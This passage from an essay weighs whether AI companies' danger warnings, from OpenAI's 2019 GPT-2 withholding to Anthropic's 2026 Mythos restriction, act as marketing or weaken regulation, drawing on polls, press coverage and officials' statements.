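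Other complaints about AI have nothing to do with warnings. Futurism mentions air pollution from a data centre in Memphis, the use of copyrighted work to train models, scams, and mental breakdowns among heavy users of chatbots. Quinnipiac University (2026) found in its March poll that 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. Gallup (2026) reports that attitudes towards AI improved for two years before they cooled in 2026, especially among young adults. The GPT-2 decision can't easily explain a change that began seven years later among people who were mostly children or teenagers in 2019.

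### Whether danger sells

Critics who cite GPT-2 usually assume that calling a product dangerous makes it more attractive. Olson supports this with research going back to the 1940s, which found that people are more persuasive, especially to educated or sceptical audiences, when they admit the weaknesses of their argument. An AI company that admits its product has risks may likewise seem more honest.

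The comparison only partly works, because a car maker that says its car is slow is admitting that the car lacks something buyers want, while a company that warns that its model is good at hacking is also advertising the model. Such a warning could sell the product better than an ordinary admission of weakness, or it could frighten buyers away, and research on arguments can't show which.

The answer probably depends on the audience. An investor or a security department may take a warning as a sign that the model is powerful, and want it. Marcus noted that Anthropic's valuation "leapt up" after the Mythos announcement, but the company's sales were also growing quickly, so the warning may not have been the cause. A member of the public may hear that the company is building something that could hurt them.

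Fast Company's *AI's got a brand problem. The CEOs aren't helping* argues that the warnings have hurt the industry's image. It cites a March 2026 NBC poll in which 57% of respondents said the risks of AI outweighed the benefits, and compares the warnings to Steve Jobs launching the iPhone by dwelling on how it might affect attention spans. If the warnings are meant to make AI popular, they have failed. They could still help the companies win investors and large customers, who matter more to their income.

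Competitors make the accusation too. According to Fast Company, Sam Altman called Anthropic's decision to limit Mythos "fear-based marketing", and OpenAI soon afterwards restricted access to a security tool of its own. In 2023 Altman had said, "We face existential risk." He may be right about Anthropic, but as a competitor he also has a reason to make the accusation.

Researchers could also run an experiment in which they show business buyers the same description of a model with and without a warning, then ask what they would pay for it and whether they believed the warning. If buyers would pay more for the model with the warning, that would support the marketing theory, but it would not show that the company had planned the effect. A sincere warning can also be good for business, and OpenAI employees were worried about GPT-2 months before there was an announcement to promote.

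### Whether it led to worse decisions

The most serious charge against the GPT-2 decision is that it made governments less willing to act. Proving this would require a case in which an official rejected a safety measure and cited GPT-2 as a reason, but no such case appears to be known. American officials who dismissed warnings about AI usually gave other reasons.

In October 2025, David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", which means influencing rules to favour one's own company. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that Sacks was answering a post by Jack Clark and blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) summarises the charge as a claim that talk of AI safety is merely a commercial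 tactic.

This is close to what critics had said about OpenAI in 2019, and it was aimed at one of the people who wrote the GPT-2 announcement. But Sacks was complaining about state laws that he thought Anthropic had encouraged, and he had a reason to object to them whether or not he remembered GPT-2. Three months later, he warned that too much pessimism could make America lose the AI race (Bove, 2026, *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’*). An official who thinks the public is too pessimistic is worried that people believe the warnings.

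Donald Trump went further in September 2026, calling the fears about AI a hoax, according to Interia. Fortune attributes his opposition to a slowdown to his concern that China would gain an advantage. That concern would remain even if he accepted every warning, so restoring the companies' credibility might not have changed his policy.

In some ways, Mythos had the opposite effect to the one critics of GPT-2 would expect. In June 2026, the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* said that the reaction to the model was pushing American policy towards more central control of powerful AI. The research institute worried that governments would go too far, concentrating power in a few companies and agencies while neglecting repairs to vulnerable computer systems. Officials had evidently taken the warning about Mythos seriously, despite the columns about GPT-2's release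 in 2019.

OpenAI is the clearest case of an organisation drawing a lesson from GPT-2. In 2025 it described its treatment of the model as excessively cautious, in a document that presented release as the normal way to learn about risks. The false alarm would have done real harm if this reasoning had led OpenAI to release a dangerous model. In 2026, however, it restricted the hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra and cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, so it was still willing to hold back a model when it found a reason to in its own tests.
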